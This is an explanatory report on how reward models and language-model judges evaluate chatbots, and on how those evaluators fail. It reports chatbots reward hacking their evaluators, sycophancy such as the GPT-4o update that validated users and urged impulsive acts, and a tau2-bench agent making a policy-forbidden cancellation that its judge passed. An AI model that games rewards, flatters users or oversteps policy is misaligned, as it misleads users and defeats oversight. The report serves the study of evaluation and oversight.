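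The main practical difference is how developers can respond to replies that fool the evaluator. With a judge, they can forbid a known trick in the prompt within minutes. But this fix may not last, as Gandhi and colleagues found, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem for Liu and colleagues either. Reward models have the advantage that developers can retrain them on the replies that fooled them.

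A fair comparison would train the same chatbot against each kind of evaluator and have people judge the results. In the closest experiment, Yu and colleagues trained one chatbot with RewardAnything and another with a Skywork reward model, using the same 2,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the first chatbot's replies to be better, but it had probably helped to label RewardAnything's training data, so its judgement was not independent. There is no good evidence yet that either kind of evaluator is safer in general.

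Short training runs can avoid reward hacking. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small model trained for 100 steps on questions with known answers, and its average reward never exceeded its true accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, though, the sharpest changes with reasoning judges began only after about 700 steps.

### Remedies

Fresh labels are the most direct remedy, because they cover the replies that the chatbot writes now. When new labels are too expensive, developers can reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model during the chatbot's training, giving more weight to labelled replies that the current chatbot is likely to write. The method improved results on summaries and chatbot replies, but it can't help much with a new habit that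 appears in none of the labelled replies.

An *ensemble* combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If one model gives a padded reply 8 and another gives it 5, the chatbot gets 5, but if both give it 8, the ensemble makes no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *RubricArmor* describes a similar idea for prompted judges, which is to leave out some of the criteria at random at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

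A *held-out evaluator* scores the chatbot but never supplies its rewards. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) used two extra judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to confirm that chatbots trained with a new kind of reward model beat those trained with older kinds. Adding judges is a useful check against the quirks of a single judge, but Liu and colleagues' results show why it can't replace human evaluators.

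### Checking with a few hundred new ratings

To check whether an evaluator still works on newer chatbots, a developer can have the same people compare pairs of replies from old systems and pairs from new ones. If the evaluator's accuracy falls on the new pairs while the raters agree with one another as much as before, distribution shift is the likely cause. If the raters' agreement falls too, the new pairs may just be harder. A fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent could easily be chance with 100 pairs in each group, but probably isn't with 200.

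When a criterion changes, the evaluator needs to be tested on a different sample. If a new rule reverses the right answer in only 5 per cent of ordinary pairs, an evaluator that still applies the old rule loses at most 5 points of accuracy, which a small test would miss. The developer should collect pairs on which the two rules disagree, such as a hint and a full explanation for a pupil who has an exam in ten minutes. People choose under the new rule, and the judge chooses once with the old prompt and once with the new one. If people choose the explanation on 50 pairs where the old rule favoured the hint, and the judge switches to it on only 15, the new prompt has mostly failed to change the judge's choices.

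Reward hacking shows up only in the trained chatbot's own replies, so a fixed test set can't detect it. At several points in training, people should compare the chatbot's current replies with those it wrote before training, without knowing which are which. A reward score that rises while the human win rate stays flat or falls is a warning sign of reward hacking. A hundred comparisons give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to catch a collapse like the one in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment but not a slow decline. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for replies with unusually high scores and little independent support, which are good candidates for extra human ratings. The developer should keep these ratings separate from those of the random sample, because including them would make the chatbot look worse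 than it is.

These ratings also have errors. If the developer uses the same 100 ratings to choose the best of twenty versions of the chatbot, the raters will probably have overrated the winner by chance, so the developer needs a new set of ratings to measure how good it is.

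## What ratings and transcripts leave out

New ratings can show that an evaluator no longer agrees with people, but they can't correct for what those people got wrong or couldn't have known. A rater may enjoy being flattered, may not know whether a chatbot actually booked the ticket it promised, and rarely finds out whether a pupil remembered the lesson a month later. Averaging raters' scores also hides any differences in what they want from a chatbot.

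### Flattery that earns good ratings

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

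The checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Like the new reward, the user trial largely measured whether people liked the replies, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that people enjoyed. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, and it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

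Agreement isn't always a fault, since a user who is right deserves to hear it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, across three collections of human preferences. The "gap" in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

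| Collection | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only slightly preferred replies that agreed with the user, and in two of the collections this preference was weaker or absent when the user was wrong about a moral matter. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, perhaps because its voters judge replies to their own messages and are keener to be told they are right. But the two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different chatbots, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

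Even a mild preference can grow during training. According to the analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a chatbot more sycophantic, to a first approximation, if replies that agree with a false claim score higher on average than replies that don't. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies have one score and all others have another, the usual training objective gives

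$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where Δ is the gap between the two scores and β is how strongly training pursues a high score. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing reply. The Bradley-Terry gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A chatbot that agreed with 40 per cent of false claims before training would agree with 50 per cent when β is 1, and 84 per cent when β is 5.

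Users can penalise only the harm they notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The share of thumbs-up was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and well below average when they had handed over a personal judgement or action to Claude. Many users in the latter group expressed regret in the same conversation.

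A specialised reward model can learn to penalise flattery if its raters know when the user is wrong and mark down replies that agree anyway. Keeping only the labels on which raters agree won't help if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from shared working conditions. Broader training may not be enough either. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. The share of replies that took over the user's judgement changed little.

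### Prompted judges learned from ratings too

A developer can instruct a general-purpose judge to penalise flattery, and the judge may be able to recognise false claims, which gives it an advantage over a reward model trained on users' votes. But the judge is usually an assistant itself, and human feedback is still central to training assistants. It may therefore have learned the same tendency to agree with users that the developer wants it to catch.

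A judge's instructions can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness favoured replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also used a second set of criteria that favoured the opposite of each value, and trained copies of a small Llama model on a judge's scores under each set.

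After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values were wrongly agreeing with the user on 39.9 per cent of test prompts, and the copies trained on the opposites on 36.9 per cent. Training with a neutral judge resulted in 37.9 per cent. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen the values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Still, the gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

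The fault was at least visible in the written criteria before training began. A developer who reads "avoid contentious corrections" can delete it, but can detect a reward model's preference for agreement only by testing for it.

### What happened outside the conversation

A chatbot can be polite and clear and still do the wrong thing. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* using tau2-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed it.

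The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the messages and the record of the agent's actions in 2,160 such conversations. It repeated its own verdict 98.2 per cent of the time but agreed only 56.2 per cent of the time with tau2-bench's scoring, which checks the final database against the correct one. The judge passed about 96 per cent of the conversations. The benchmark passed 53 per cent, so a judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with it almost as often. Im's counts give a kappa of only about 0.07.

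Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. They found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, including 11 in which it made a change that it should not have made. They judged 55 conversations correct in every respect. Im compared the judges with the benchmark's scoring and with a simple rule that fails a conversation if the database changed when it shouldn't have, or didn't change when it should have.

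| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 to 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 6 to 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The judges could see that the agent had changed the database, but they had to work out whether it was allowed to. Giving GPT-4.1 mini the policy made no real difference, and giving it to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol made that judge so strict that it failed most of the correct conversations. People also found this difficult: even after the two annotators had discussed their criteria and tried again, their kappa on whether the agent had followed the policy was only 0.31.

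The rule scores perfectly on forbidden changes almost by definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task's answer key did not include one. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught fewer of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Most of the ones it missed were changes that should have happened but had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. The rule still needs little compute and raises few false alarms, so it is worth running alongside a judge, but someone first has to specify which kinds of request should lead to a change.

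Judges can do much better when they receive the relevant evidence. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a strong judge and a set of fixed checks examined the same captured evidence about websites and agreed in 97.7 per cent of 555 cases. In the other 13, the judge passed something that the checks had failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly uses a program to establish from the log which files an agent opened, and a judge only to decide whether the agent disclosed what it had skipped.

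Im did not test a reward model, but one that reads only the conversation would have the same limitation. Developers could train it on whether the final database was correct, and it might learn which kinds of conversation tend to go wrong, but it still couldn't determine whether a particular booking exists. Both kinds of evaluator could use the database records if developers included them in the input.

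### What happens afterwards

A good rating doesn't show that a tutor helped a pupil learn. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) measured learning directly. Nearly 2,400 students took a practice section of the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems.

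The experts clearly preferred some AI tutors to others, but the students' gains did not differ detectably among the 12 tutors compared (p = 0.755). This does not rule out a link between the experts' preferences and learning, because the experts rated the lesson plans and problems, not the conversations, and gains on a single test are very noisy. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 16 points. With roughly 160 students per tutor, the difference between two tutors has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, more than half the whole benefit of tutoring. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,000 students per tutor.

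How fast a tutor replies may also matter, and an ordinary transcript doesn't record it. In the maths sessions, students whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems gained more. These are only correlations, and they did not hold in the verbal sessions.

Students took the second test straight after the tutoring, so it can't show what they remembered later. Northcutt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved pupils' maths practice results but lowered their results once the help was gone. Pupils who push a tutor for the answer, as many did in the chats described under "Tutoring", might well rate that kind of help highly.

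Measuring what a student does next is easier than measuring learning. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, compared two AI tutors that a programming course at Berkeley used in different years. When a judge labelled teaching quality, the tutors were less than 6 points apart on all eight criteria. The judge also compared each student's code before and after the feedback to see which sentences of feedback the student had acted on. By this measure, the newer tutor was ahead by 9 to 21 points on every assignment. Acting on feedback was also more closely linked than teaching quality to whether students found the feedback helpful. However, acting on feedback is not the same as learning, and the two tutors had different students.

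Emotional support has a similar gap between how a conversation feels and what it achieves. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' well-being. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to dislike, but users may be satisfied without having recovered or learned anything.

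A general-purpose judge can only predict later outcomes from what usually works. A specialised reward model could in principle learn from measured outcomes instead of ratings, but comparing just two tutors already takes large samples, so training one this way would probably need a lot of data.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose half the users of a tutoring service prefer hints and half prefer full explanations, and each user picks the preferred kind nine times out of ten. Hints then win half the comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled labels gives hints and explanations the same score and predicts users' choices no better than chance. An evaluator given each user's group would be right 90 per cent of the time, scoring hints 2.2 higher for one group and explanations 2.2 higher for the other.

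Almost every user has a clear and stable preference, but the pooled labels look just like those of users who don't care either way. Two users from the same group agree 82 per cent of the time and two from different groups 18 per cent, so overall agreement is at chance. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the labels are noise and that the agreement ceiling is very low. Collecting more labels wouldn't change the result unless the researcher also recorded who gave each one.

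When users disagree, training a chatbot to get the highest score can favour the larger group. If 60 per cent of users usually prefer hints and the other 40 per cent usually reject them, hints could win 58 per cent of comparisons. The chatbot would then learn to give hints every time, even to the users who usually reject them.

One remedy is to give each rater separate parameters, as LLM-Rubric does. Another is to tell the evaluator what the user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each evaluator chose the answer that met the criteria.

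| Evaluator | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B, a general reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 as a judge | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as a judge | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the user's criteria and history | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that current evaluators struggle with personal preferences, but the evaluators in the first three rows received no information about the user, so they could not personalise their judgements. They probably did better than chance because some personal criteria are things most people want. The answers that avoided the criteria were also slightly worse in general, with human ratings for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale. The last row is close to a best case, since the judge had the same criteria Gemini had used to write the answers.

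Developers rarely have such a list. When Ma and colleagues gave evaluators some of the user's past questions instead, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

Personal information can also encourage flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, 14 chatbots wrongly agreed with the user 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The experiment did not test judges, but a judge that knows what a user believes could plausibly make the same mistake.

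Reward models and language model judges can both represent different preferences if someone specifies whose preferences to apply. This is easier with a language model judge because the criteria can go straight into its prompt. Neither kind of evaluator can determine whose preferences should count. A pupil may want the answer and her teacher may want her to work it out, and the company that runs the AI tutor has to choose between them.

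### Can written reasons expose mistakes?

Unlike a score, a written reason can be checked against the transcript, but only if it refers to something specific, such as the tutor revealing the answer in turn 4. A reason such as "the reply is warm and supportive" gives a teacher nothing specific to look for, and a persuasive but wrong reason could even discourage her from checking.

Reasons also allow some automatic checks. The judge in *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, lists separate findings as well as an overall verdict. A program then sets the overall verdict to fail if any finding is a fail, and to pass if all the findings are passes. This removes contradictions between the findings and the verdict, but *CXBench* acknowledges that it does not show that the findings are correct. Requiring a reason with every verdict also didn't stop Im's judges from passing forbidden changes.

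The reason a judge gives may be correct without being what caused its verdict. The older judges that picked the first conversation about 90 per cent of the time were clearly responding to its position, but a judge asked to explain such a choice would probably write about the conversation's quality. It is unclear how often current judges' explanations leave out the real cause.

A developer can test a judge's stated reason by changing the feature it mentions and rerunning the comparison. If the stated reason for preferring a tutor's reply is its guiding question, the developer can replace the question with a plain statement of about the same length. If the verdict stays the same over many such pairs, the questions probably weren't the cause. The same test works on a reward model, because the change in score shows how much the question contributed.
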